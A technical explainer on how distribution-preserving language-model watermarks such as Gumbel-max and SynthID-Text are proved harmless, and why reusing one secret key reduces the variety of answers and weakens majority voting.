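# When safety interventions proved to be harmless turn out to have costs

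## What a proof of harmlessness claims

Some safety measures for AI systems come with a mathematical proof that they leave a valued property of the system unchanged. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), points out that such a proof covers every possible prompt, whereas experiments can miss a whole class of prompts on which a measure does damage. The hard part is working out which property the proof covers.

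Watermarks for language models are a well-studied case. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, choosing each one by a random draw. The Gumbel-max watermark replaces the random numbers used in the draw with numbers calculated from a secret key and the last few tokens, so anyone with the key can later recognise the pattern. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) restate the proof that each token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it, and also note that regenerating the same prompt always produces identical text.

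The same prompt and key yield the same numbers for the first draw, so the first token is the same. The second draw then follows the same text, so the second token is also the same, and so on to the end of the answer. A user who dislikes an answer and presses "regenerate" may therefore get the same answer again. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this case. The proof is correct, but it concerns the probability of a token before anyone has chosen the key, and the provider chose the key long before the user asked for an answer.

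### Three measures, two promises

A watermark puts a statistical pattern into a text or image that a detector can find later. The watermarks discussed here are distribution-preserving, which means they leave the probability of each output unchanged on average over the secret key. They are also called unbiased, distortion-free or non-distortionary.

Certified defenses guard against small changes to an input that would flip a model's decision. In randomized smoothing, a common technique, a program adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and combines the results. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, calls this combination a new, "smoothed" classifier. The program then computes a certificate, which states that no change up to a given size (the certified radius) can alter the smoothed classifier's decision.

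Exact unlearning removes chosen items from a model's training data after training. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, the resulting model must be as if it had never been trained on those items. Retraining on the remaining data achieves this directly. Another method uses less compute: it splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the model whose shard held the deleted item.

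Proofs about these measures concern two separate claims, that the measure does no harm and that it protects as stated, and proving one does not prove the other.

A proof that a watermark preserves the output distribution shows that the watermark is harmless, but not that a detector will find it in a short text, or in a long one after someone has edited it. Zhao and colleagues therefore define output quality, false alarms and robustness to editing separately. Their definition of robustness requires a stated class of edits, since no useful watermark can survive every edit. A robustness certificate guarantees protection, but it does not show that the protection is harmless. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that the smoothing theorem holds for any classifier, but that useful certificates usually require training on noisy data, which raises the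 cost of training and lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Exact unlearning guarantees that the deleted data have no remaining influence, but whether the model is as good as before depends on how much those data had contributed.

*Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that if a watermark spoiled the text, a user could detect it by the drop in quality, so a watermark that users cannot detect must leave quality intact. The inference is sound. But being unable to detect a watermark in one answer is different from being unable to detect it across a thousand, and the conclusion about quality holds only for the number of answers over which the watermark is undetectable.

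### The probability behind the proofs

For the purposes of a proof, a language model is a rule that gives every possible next token a probability, based on the text so far. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and", after which "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and "sugary" is very unlikely. Sampling means drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the model defines a distribution over answers. Ordinary sampling makes a fresh draw from that distribution each time somebody asks.

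Hu and colleagues illustrate what a watermark does to such a distribution with a toy service that returns a random bit, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. To watermark it, the provider picks a secret key, also 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the service then always returns that key. Someone who makes a single request without knowing the key still has a 1/2 chance of receiving a 0, because half of the possible keys produce it. In this sense the watermark preserves the distribution on average over random keys, even though the output for any particular key is fixed.

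A second request exposes the difference. The probabilities of one answer form a single-draw distribution, and the probabilities of several answers taken together form a joint distribution. For two requests to the bit service, the joint distributions are these:

| First and second answer | Probability without watermark | Probability with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
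| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each answer on its own is still an even bet. The pair has lost half of its possible values.

Total variation distance, also called statistical distance, measures this. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For one request to the bit service, the distance is 0. For two it is 1/2, and the event with the largest gap is that both answers agree, which has probability 1/2 without the watermark and 1 with it. For ten requests the distance is 1 − 1/512, or about 0.998. An observer who initially considers a watermark as likely as not can therefore guess correctly whether the service has one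 75% of the time after two answers and 99.9% of the time after ten.

Real watermarks do much better than the bit service because their numbers depend on the preceding tokens as well as the key, and so change from one position to the next. But when the same numbers are used twice, the outputs taken together can still differ statistically from ordinary samples. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) shows that for one scheme, the statistical distance from ordinary samples over several requests is at most the probability of reusing part of the key sequence. The bound is therefore useful when reuse is rare, but if reuse is certain, it allows any distance at all.

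Many proofs also hold only against an attacker with stated powers. The threat model specifies the limits on what that attacker can see, change and do. Zhao and colleagues give two definitions for watermarks that differ in these powers. Under the weaker one, a program receives a single answer, may query the original model freely, and must determine whether the answer carries a watermark. Under the stronger one, the program may also query the watermarked model, choosing each prompt based on earlier answers. A watermark that passes the stronger test is undetectable, and it preserves every measure of quality that a program can compute efficiently, including measures that compare many answers. The stronger definition still requires the program to run in a reasonable time, because no watermark can be undetectable to an observer with unlimited computing power.

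### How a true theorem supports a false sentence

Hu and colleagues write that their watermark does not affect performance "in any downstream tasks", but their definition covers only tasks in which each piece of text gets its own score. For any such scoring rule, the average score over answers and keys must be the same with and without the watermark. Machine translation fits the definition, since each translation is scored separately. In their experiment, the model scored 21.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, without a watermark, and 21.7 and 21.8 with their two watermarks. An older watermark that shifts the model's probabilities lowered the score to 19.5 at its strongest setting.

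A user may ask for ten gift ideas and want them to differ, or a program may sample ten solutions and choose the majority answer. Variety and majorities are properties of a set of answers, so a theorem about the score of one answer does not cover them, and the claim about "any downstream task" is false in the ordinary sense of the words. Hu and colleagues do offer a stronger guarantee for several answers, provided the software records the contexts it has already used and omits the watermark when one recurs.

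Companies now make claims of this sort about their products. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU AI Act, using a method without "any practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's outputs". The method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Sander and colleagues credit with avoiding the fixed outputs of Gumbel-max, so the crude form of the regenerate problem should not arise. Anthropic cites its own internal tests and two Google DeepMind studies. One study compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on live traffic and found no statistically significant difference. In the other, a controlled study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side. This is good evidence about individual answers, but much weaker evidence about how alike a large batch of answers to one prompt will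 be. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a technical explainer, notes that Anthropic has not disclosed which settings it uses, and recommends that scientists who generate and score many candidates measure the effect on diversity themselves.

In Anthropic's analogy, players of a board game take their dice rolls from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, and the game is as random for them as ever. This holds for one game, but if the next game started at the same digit, every roll would repeat. The random starting place corresponds to the random key assumed in the proofs, and a provider that keeps one key has made that random choice only once. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) concludes that evaluators should repeat the same prompt and measure what happens, rather than assume that a distortion-free watermark causes no distortion.

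### Five questions for any claim

The same few gaps between theorem and sentence recur across watermarks, certificates and unlearning. Five questions find most of them.

1. What stays the same, and compared with which baseline? For a watermark the baseline is the unwatermarked model. For randomized smoothing it is the smoothed model, whose answers may differ from those of the model the owner started with; *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) warns that its method is unsuitable where the two must agree, as in physics simulations. For unlearning the baseline is a model retrained without the deleted data, and even there "exact" can have two senses. *IDSISA* (2026), which adds a step in which retrained models learn from the outputs of others, keeps the guarantee that no deleted data influence the retrained part but gives up the guarantee that the result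 matches retraining from scratch.

2. Over what does the guarantee average, and for how many uses does it hold? *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) states openly that its guarantee holds after averaging over keys, while deployed systems typically reuse one. Its tests therefore fixed the key and drew 60 images for each of 60 prompts. Variety stayed within 1.3% of normal for the new method, but fell by 9.1% and 13.2% for two other image watermarks, Gaussian Shading and SEAL. Certificates from smoothing raise the question in another form, because they rest on random noise and are occasionally wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%. That is small for one image; at the full 0.1%, a million images would bring about a thousand errors.

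3. Who is watching, and may they adapt? A human reader of one answer is a weak observer. A user who can choose prompts is a stronger one, and Hu and colleagues supply a prompt that such a user could try: "Generate a random bit (0 or 1)". Without the record of used contexts, the watermark would give itself away by returning the same bit again and again.

4. Are the premises true of real inputs? Hu and colleagues call repeated contexts rare in practice, and within one answer they usually are. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, found the reverse across several answers to one request: when every answer passes through the same stock phrase just before its conclusion, repeats become the norm. A certificate likewise assumes that the attacker makes a small change of one stated type, and an attacker who alters the input in some other way has left the theorem behind without contradicting it.

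5. Does the running code match the proof? The framework of Hu and colleagues can preserve the joint distribution of any number of answers if the record of contexts persists. In their experiments they cleared the record before each batch, so the guarantee covered one batch at a time, as they say themselves. Sander and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for repeated contexts within a single answer and left it off in their main tests, on the ground that such repeats are rare. Settings matter too. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or either of two other sampling settings from its default.

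## Find out what the watermark proof preserves

A proof about a watermark starts from the step in which the software chooses one token. Sander and colleagues found that two methods for that step, Gumbel-max and the tournament sampling used in SynthID-Text, gave the best combinations of detectability and text quality. Both come with proofs short enough to check by hand.

### Gumbel-max, step by step

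For each candidate token v, Gumbel-max uses a keyed function to compute a number R_v between 0 and 1 from the secret key, the last few tokens of the text (the context window) and v itself. The same inputs always give the same number, but nobody without the key can tell these numbers from random ones. Gumbel-max then outputs the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for v.

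The exponent favours likely tokens. An unlikely token has a large exponent, and raising a number below 1 to a high power shrinks it, so the token can be chosen only if its R_v is close to 1.

Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B a probability of 0.3, and the keyed function returns R_A = 0.5 and R_B = 0.8. Then A scores 0.5^(1/0.7) = 0.372 and B scores 0.8^(1/0.3) = 0.475. The watermark selects B because its score is higher, even though its probability is lower. It would have selected A if R_A had been above 0.594.

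This calculation uses the token probabilities after the provider has applied its sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how varied the choice of tokens is. The watermark preserves that adjusted distribution.

### Why each token keeps its probability

The proof treats the R_v as independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For each token v, let Z_v = −ln(R_v)/p_v. Since ln(R_v^(1/p_v)) equals −Z_v, the token with the largest score has the smallest Z_v. In the example, Z_A is 0.990 and Z_B is 0.744, so B is chosen, as before.

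Z_v is greater than z exactly when R_v is less than e^(−p_v z), which happens with probability e^(−p_v z). So Z_v is an exponential random variable with rate p_v, the usual model for the waiting time until an event that happens p_v times per unit of time on average. Choosing a token is therefore like a race between waiting times, in which likely tokens tend to finish early.

Token v wins at time z if its waiting time is z and every other token has a longer one. The first condition has probability density p_v e^(−p_v z), and the second has probability e^(−p_u z) for each other token u. Multiplying all these terms gives p_v e^(−z), because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. Integrating over z from 0 to infinity gives p_v, so each token wins with exactly the probability the model gave it.

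With two tokens, we can check this more directly. A wins when R_A is greater than R_B^(7/3). For a given R_B, this has probability 1 − R_B^(7/3), which averages to 1 − 3/10, or 0.7, over all values of R_B.

The averaging is over the numbers R_v. Once the key and the context are fixed, so are the numbers, and B wins every time.

### Detection needs entropy

The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. For each token, it recalculates R and adds −ln(1 − R) to a total. In text that is independent of the key, R is uniform and each term averages 1. The total for T tokens then follows a gamma distribution, so the provider can set the false-alarm rate exactly.

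In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of R, because a high R helps a token win. In the example, B adds 1.61 to the total. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the distribution of R for a winning token of probability p. The average of that distribution is 1/(1 + p). The average R is therefore 0.99 for a winner with probability 0.01, 0.59 for a winner with probability 0.7, and 0.5 for a token the model was certain to choose, the same as in text without a watermark.

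The signal therefore depends on how much choice the model had. Entropy measures this as the average of −log p over the possible tokens, and it is zero when only one token is possible. When a model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the average term in the detector's total rises from 1 to 1.5, and with four it rises to 2.08. A model reciting a well-known poem has almost no choice, so the recitation carries almost no watermark.

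This limit comes from preserving the distribution. If the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, a watermark can't mark that answer without changing it.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini chatbot. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. The keyed function gives every token in the vocabulary a score g of 0 or 1, with equal probability. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair wins, and ties are broken at random. The winners are then paired in the next layer, which uses new scores. Three layers reduce eight candidates to four, then two, then one, which becomes the next token.

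In a single match, let r be the total probability of all tokens with a score of 1. A token w with a score of 0 can win only if the other candidate also has a score of 0. Settling a tie at random has the same effect as keeping the first candidate drawn, so w wins with probability p(w)(1 − r). A token w with a score of 1 wins ties with probability p(w)r. It also beats any candidate with a score of 0, whether w was drawn first or second, which adds 2p(w)(1 − r). Its total probability of winning is therefore p(w)(2 − r).

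One formula covers both cases, and Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, use it to run a tournament without drawing any candidates:

p′(w) = p(w)(1 + g(w) − r)

For the model that gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, there are four equally likely settings of the scores:

| g(A) | g(B) | r | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
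| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

The last column averages 0.70, the original probability. The same happens with any vocabulary. Each g averages 1/2, so r also averages 1/2, and the factor 1 + g(w) − r averages 1. A second layer starts from the first layer's probabilities and preserves them on average too, provided its scores are independent of the first layer's.

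The proof requires exactly two candidates in each match. With three, A wins with probability 0.343 when only B has a score of 1, because all three candidates must then be A. When only A has a score of 1, it wins with probability 0.973. The average over the four settings falls to 0.679. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for providers willing to lose some quality for stronger detection.

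To detect the watermark, software averages the g scores of the tokens in a text. Without a watermark, the average is about 0.5. In the example, the chosen token has a score of 1 with probability 0.605 in the first layer. If the model had been certain of A, this probability would have stayed at 0.5, so this detector needs entropy too.

A single layer leaves some of the choice to chance. Even when B scores higher, A wins 49% of the time. Later layers remove more of this randomness. In the example, the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent draws give the same token, is 0.58 for the original model. It rises to 0.624 on average after one layer, and the formula implies an average above 0.89 after 30 layers, the number Dathathri and colleagues generally used. For one key and one context, a deep tournament therefore comes fairly close to the fixed choice of Gumbel-max, even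 though its average over keys exactly matches the original model's distribution.

### Four guarantees and their names

Both proofs so far establish single-token preservation, which means that each token, given the text before it, keeps its original probability when averaged over fresh random numbers. Users read whole answers, often several, so researchers have defined stronger guarantees.

Single-response preservation requires that the probability of a complete answer y under the watermark, averaged over keys, equal the model's own probability of y, for every prompt x and every possible y.

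Many-response preservation requires the probability of a set of K answers to K prompts, averaged over keys, to equal the product of the unwatermarked model's probabilities for the separate answers. All K answers share one key, so the averaging comes after multiplying their watermarked probabilities under each key. A watermark can preserve the probabilities of each answer separately and still fail this requirement, as the service that always returned the same random bit did.

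An undetectable watermark must pass a test in which a program chooses the prompts, runs as many as it has time for, and looks for any difference between text generated with and without the watermark.

Papers use different names for the first three guarantees:

| Guarantee | Dathathri and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | Single-token non-distortion | Step-wise distortion-free | Unbiased reweighting |
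| Single-response | Single-sequence non-distortion | Weakly distortion-free | One-shot-undetectable |
| Many-response | K-sequence non-distortion | Strongly distortion-free | n-shot-undetectable |

Definitions in the same row differ in detail. For example, Wu and colleagues require strong preservation for any number of answers, while Dathathri and colleagues fix the number of answers, K, in advance.

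A claim that a watermark is "distortion-free" or "undetectable" is incomplete without a definition, because papers use each word in more than one way. Sander and colleagues call a watermark distortion-free if it preserves the distribution of single tokens, but in the watermarking survey *SoK*, the word means that it preserves the distribution of whole responses. Hu and colleagues call a watermark undetectable if a stated number of answers to one prompt have the same distribution with and without it. Cryptographers use the word for a watermark that passes a test in which a program chooses its own prompts and tries to detect the watermark.

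The weakest guarantee, as He and colleagues word it, is that unbiased watermarking preserves the next-token distribution "when averaged over fresh watermark randomness". The randomness must be fresh, and this is the condition that most often fails.

### How a repeated context breaks the guarantee for a response

The keyed function depends on the context window, so if the same few tokens occur twice in an answer, the function returns the same numbers twice. The draws at those two places are therefore not independent.

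Suppose a model always gives A probability 0.7 and B probability 0.3, the context window is one token, and the prompt ends in A. Under Gumbel-max, 70% of keys choose A next. With those keys, the context is A again and the numbers are the same, so the software keeps choosing A. The answer AAA should have probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, but with the watermark it has probability 0.7. Even the second token on its own has the wrong distribution, since it is A with probability 0.91 instead of 0.7.

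A one-layer tournament does less damage because it leaves some randomness in each draw. The average of p′(A)³ over the four settings of the scores is 0.389, and adding layers raises it towards 0.7.

The single-token proof is still correct in this example. It assumes fresh numbers, and the second draw did not have them.

Real watermarks use longer windows. Dathathri and colleagues used four tokens, and exact repeats of that length are less common than repeats of one token. They still occur, and earlier research had found that the repeated bias could send a model into loops. A count by He and colleagues found that 231 of 5,454 token positions, or about 4%, had a four-token context that had already appeared. They used a technical document that they built from a published outage report and three analyses written by a model. The figure is only a rough guide because the document is longer than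 most chatbot answers and only partly written by a model. But one repeat is enough to break the exact guarantee for a response, and a long answer will probably contain one. The count doesn't measure how much a reader would notice.

### Repeated context masking

Hu and colleagues' remedy is for the software to keep a list of used contexts and make an ordinary random draw whenever one recurs. Dathathri and colleagues call this repeated context masking.

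In the example, the first A after the prompt comes from the watermark and has probability 0.7. The next two tokens follow a context already on the list, so they are ordinary draws with probability 0.7 each. The answer AAA therefore has probability 0.343 again.

The general proof goes through the answer one token at a time. When the context is new, the keyed function returns numbers unrelated to all earlier ones, so the single-token proof applies. When the context has appeared before, the model samples the next token in the ordinary way. In both cases, the next token has its original probability whatever came before, and multiplying these probabilities gives the model's own probability for the whole answer.

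The provider's guarantee depends on how long the software keeps the list. The proof covers one answer if the software clears the list after each answer, and K answers together if the list goes back over the last K. Dathathri and colleagues cleared it after each answer in most of their experiments, and this is their standard configuration. They report that it preserves text quality and allows good detection of the watermark, but somewhat reduces variety between answers.

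Sander and colleagues use two secret keys to delay the need for masking. One key supplies the numbers the first time a context appears, and the other supplies them the second time. An ordinary draw is not needed until the third appearance.

### The price of covering many answers

Masked tokens carry no watermark, so a longer list weakens the signal. It also requires more storage and checking. More generally, Dathathri and colleagues write that stronger guarantees can reduce detectability and increase computation, while weaker ones can reduce text quality and diversity.

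A permanent list would extend the guarantee to any number of answers, but every server that answers users would have to consult the same list. Answers to popular prompts would also lose their watermark over time, because the first token after a given prompt could carry the watermark only once, as could the token after any stock phrase the model uses.

This result is compatible with a theorem by Wu and colleagues, who proved that no watermark can be strongly distortion-free under key collisions, that is, when it uses the same pseudorandom numbers more than once. The theorem shows that a draw with reused numbers cannot carry any signal if it preserves the joint distribution. Masking preserves the distribution by giving up the signal in those draws.

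A provider could instead avoid collisions by using a new key for each answer. The detector would then have to try every key, and each attempt is another chance of a false alarm. By the formula of Wu and colleagues, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate for one key would have a 63% rate for 100 keys. Raising the threshold brings the rate back down, but the detector misses more watermarked text.

### What undetectability adds

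Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) introduced the strictest guarantee, undetectability, in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. Under this guarantee, a program that runs in a reasonable time and chooses its own prompts can do only negligibly better than chance at telling the watermarked model from the original.

"Reasonable" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter, λ, which also sets the length of the key. The program's running time is reasonable if it grows no faster than a polynomial in λ, such as λ² or λ³. Its advantage over guessing is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ.

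According to Christ and colleagues, Aaronson's version of Gumbel-max appeared to guarantee indistinguishability only as long as no two outputs shared a passage of a certain length. A user who chooses the prompts can easily break that condition, for instance by asking for many answers that begin with the same sentence.

An undetectable watermark also preserves every quality measure that a program can compute efficiently. Suppose a program scores the variety of a batch of answers from 0 to 1, and the watermark lowers the average score from 0.60 to 0.55. Someone could then test for the watermark by requesting 4,000 batches and checking whether their average score is below 0.575. By a standard bound on sampling error, the chance of a mistake is below 1%. A fast test this reliable would contradict undetectability, so the watermark cannot cause such a drop. The same reasoning applies to any efficiently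 computable measure, even if nobody named it in advance.

### How to build one, and what it assumes

Christ and colleagues need numbers that are fresh in every answer, but without a list of used contexts. Their solution is to let the answer itself supply the freshness. They treat text as a string of bits, with about 17 bits for each token in a vocabulary the size of GPT-4's, and proceed in three steps:

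1. The software draws the first bits with real randomness. For each one it adds −log₂ of that bit's probability to a running total, which measures how much chance went into the text so far.
2. When the total reaches λ, the software saves the text so far as a label for this answer.
3. From then on, it feeds the label and the position of each bit into the keyed function. It outputs a 1 if the resulting number is no greater than the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise.

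Each label has a probability of at most 2^(−λ), so two answers almost never share one. If λ is 128, a common choice in cryptography, the chance that any two of a trillion answers share a label is about 1.5 × 10^(−15). If an answer contains too little randomness to reach the total, the software never adds a watermark. For example, a user who asks the model to reply with only the word "yes" gets an ordinary answer, which reveals nothing about the watermark.

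The guarantee holds for any model, prompts and text, provided that one-way functions exist and the key stays secret. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. If the provider publishes the key, anyone can detect the watermark, but the text remains as good as before by any measure of quality that does not depend on the key.

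Detection is much more demanding. The opening of each answer carries no watermark. With λ at 128, a model that always chose between A at 0.7 and B at 0.3 would produce about 145 tokens before the watermark began. The detector is not told where the label ends, so it must try every possible opening of the text. For each one, it checks whether the score of the remaining n bits exceeds n by more than λ√n. Even if every bit were a fair coin toss, the score would exceed n by only about 0.69 per bit on average. At that rate, with λ at 128, the excess would pass λ√n only after about 34,000 bits, or 2,000 tokens. Ordinary prose is far more predictable than coin tosses, so it would need to be much longer. A smaller λ would reduce these lengths but weaken the protection against shared labels and false alarms.

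Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, judge that none of the earlier undetectable watermarks is practical. They note that the one by Christ and colleagues does not survive edits to the text, and that two later designs rest on unrealistic assumptions about language models or the size of their vocabularies. Wang and Shang present two watermarks of their own, a practical one that they tested on Llama and Mistral models and a theoretical one that they prove undetectable. The proof relies on a different unproven assumption, that a certain problem of finding a hidden pattern in noisy bits is hard, and it does not extend to the practical watermark.

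## Test the watermark under repeated use

A provider usually keeps one key, so a customer never sees the average over keys that the proofs describe. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, point out that a watermark can match the model on average over keys without staying close to it for any fixed key. They add that this separation makes powerful detection possible, so a provider who removed it would also remove the detector's signal.

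When a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, two ordinary draws are both B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Under Gumbel-max with the same key and context, the second draw repeats the first, so both are B with probability 0.3.

Other watermarks fall between these two values. Let q be the probability of B under a given key. Two draws with that key and the same context are both B with probability q². The average of q over keys is 0.3, so the average of q² is 0.09 plus the variance of q.

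| Method | Value of q, depending on the key | Both draws are B | The two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | always 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| One-layer tournament | 0.09, 0.3 or 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Gumbel-max | 0 or 1 | 0.30 | 1 |

All three methods have the same average q, which is all that single-token preservation requires. They differ in how much q varies from key to key, and a customer who asks twice notices this variation.

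### The cost of keeping the best of several answers

Programmers often ask a model for several solutions, test each one and keep one that passes. Suppose each solution has a 30% chance of passing. Four independent solutions all fail with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so the chance that at least one passes is 76%. Four identical solutions pass or fail together, so the chance stays at 30%. With ten solutions, the figures are 97% and 30%.

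A test that scores one answer per question would miss this loss, because the average answer passes 30% of the time in both cases. The same is true of any other score: if all the answers are identical, the best one is no better than the average one, so the extra answers don't help the user.

A tournament reduces the chance of success less. If success depends on a single choice of B under a one-layer tournament, at least one of four tries succeeds 69% of the time. Adding layers makes the draws more alike and brings this figure closer to 30%.

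Majority voting also relies on independent answers. Guo and colleagues tested the default settings of the Gumbel-max watermark included in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for ten answers to each of 600 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and 600 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They took the most common answer to each question and checked whether answers with a larger share of the vote were more likely to be correct. The last column below gives the chance that a correctly answered question had a larger vote share than a wrongly answered one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

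| Task and watermark | All ten responses identical | Majority answer correct | Vote share predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answers, none | 36% | 57.1% | 83% |
| TriviaQA, short answers, Gumbel-max | 99.9% | 54.7% | 50% |
| GSM8K, none | 0% | 92.8% | 89% |
| GSM8K, Gumbel-max | 8% | 90.7% | 82% |
| GSM8K, answers in a fixed format, none | 0% | 92.8% | 91% |
| GSM8K, answers in a fixed format, Gumbel-max | 23% | 88.3% | 76% |

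Accuracy fell by between two and five percentage points. The damage to the vote share was greater, and for short answers the vote became useless as a sign of confidence. A program that sends questions to a human whenever the ten answers disagree would almost never send one.

Longer answers are less affected because they have more chances to diverge. When a context has already appeared in the same answer, the vLLM watermark masks it and the next token is drawn in the ordinary way, so two answers can differ from there. But a shared phrase such as "The answer is" gives both answers the same context again, just before the token that matters. Guo and colleagues prove that if the total variation distance between the two answers' next-token distributions is d, Gumbel-max gives them the same token with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d). At a distance of 0.2, the two agree at least two-thirds of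 the time.

A customer might try to restore variety by adding a random string to each prompt. Guo and colleagues tried this on TriviaQA with answers in a fixed format. The share of requests with ten identical responses fell from 99% to 42%, but the vote share's score recovered only to 69%, against 85% without a watermark. The random string changes how an answer begins, but the context just before the final answer is still the shared phrase.

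### Why a provider cannot simply use more keys

A key collision occurs when the same numbers appear in two places, and Wu and colleagues argue that providers cannot avoid these collisions. Their first argument is that these watermarks have a limited number of different inputs, which enough use will exhaust. A watermark that hashes the last n tokens has at most one input for each possible sequence of n tokens, one that uses the token's position has one for each position in the longest possible answer, and one that uses a fixed list of keys has one for each key.

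For watermarks that hash the preceding tokens, the number of possible contexts matters little in practice, because people send the same prompts and models repeat the same phrases. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of four allow 10²⁰ contexts, more than any service would use, but two answers to the same prompt use the same context for their first token.

Using a new secret key for each answer would prevent this, but the detector would have to try every key. If a human-written text exceeds the threshold with probability p₀ under any one key, and the results for different keys are independent, the chance of a false alarm with M keys is 1 − (1 − p₀)^M. For any fixed threshold, this approaches 1 as M grows, so with enough keys the detector would flag almost all human-written text.

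A provider can raise the threshold instead, and the amount of text needed for detection then grows slowly with the number of keys. Guo and colleagues calculate that keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% with ten keys means raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations above the average score. The expected score of a watermarked text, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of its length, so the provider needs about 1.8 times as much text for the same chance of detection. A million keys would require a threshold of about 5.6, nearly six times as much text, and a million times as much computation to search. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that unlimited keys don't work with a simple search, but a moderate number is practical for long texts.

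They also leave open the possibility of a better way to choose keys, such as the random labels of Christ and colleagues.

### Why detection rules out perfect preservation

No cleverer way of choosing tokens would solve the problem. Preserving the distribution of a single token requires the average of q to equal the model's probability p. If two draws use the same key and context, preserving their joint distribution also requires the average of q² to equal p². The variance of q is then p² − p² = 0, so q equals p for every key. The choice of token therefore no longer depends on the key, and there is no watermark to detect. This is the simplest form of Wu and colleagues' theorem.

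*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for complete answers. It fixes a prompt and a key, and treats repeated answers as independent draws from the distribution that key produces.

A detectable watermark must change the model's distribution of answers for at least some keys. If nearly every key left that distribution unchanged, watermarked and ordinary answers would look the same even to someone holding the key, and no detector could do better than guess.

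The second step shows that repetition magnifies the change. For two distributions P and Q, the Bhattacharyya coefficient is the sum of √(P(y)Q(y)) over all possible answers y. It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and is smaller otherwise. The coefficient for m independent answers is the single-answer coefficient raised to the power m, so when P and Q differ, it shrinks towards 0 as m grows. The total variation distance is at least 1 minus the coefficient, so it rises towards 1.

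In a one-layer tournament, for example, a key might raise the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.51. The coefficient for one draw is then √(0.49 × 0.7) + √(0.51 × 0.3) = 0.977. The distance is at least 0.21 after ten draws, 0.90 after 100 and 0.99 after 200. With enough answers to one prompt, an observer who knows the model's probabilities can identify the watermarked service almost without error.

The theorem does not limit what a particular user will notice. Under an undetectable watermark the distance also rises towards 1, but no efficient program without the key can use it. The theorem is also consistent with masking across several answers, which preserves their joint distribution on average over keys. The proof is about one key, for which even the first answer has the wrong distribution, and asking again only makes the difference visible.

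### One answer to many prompts, or many answers to a few

To measure the difference in practice, Wu, Cui and colleagues built UWBench, a benchmark that tests distribution-preserving watermarks in two ways. In the first test, a model answers 1,000 prompts once each, as in most earlier evaluations. In the second, it answers ten prompts 1,000 times each with the key held fixed.

The table shows results for summaries of news articles. BERTScore measures how close in meaning each summary is to one written by a person, and higher is better. KGW is a biased watermark that raises the probability of a "green" set of tokens chosen by the key, and the table shows its results at the strongest setting tested. EXP-Edit applies Gumbel-max with numbers from a fixed list, starting at a random place in the list for each answer.

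| Method | Average BERTScore, 1,000 prompts once | Gap per prompt, 10 prompts 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.3077 | 0.0026 |
| KGW, strongest setting | 0.2769 | 0.0297 |
| EXP-Edit | 0.3114 | 0.0422 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.3049 | 0.0159 |
| γ-reweight (Hu and colleagues) | 0.3032 | 0.0071 |

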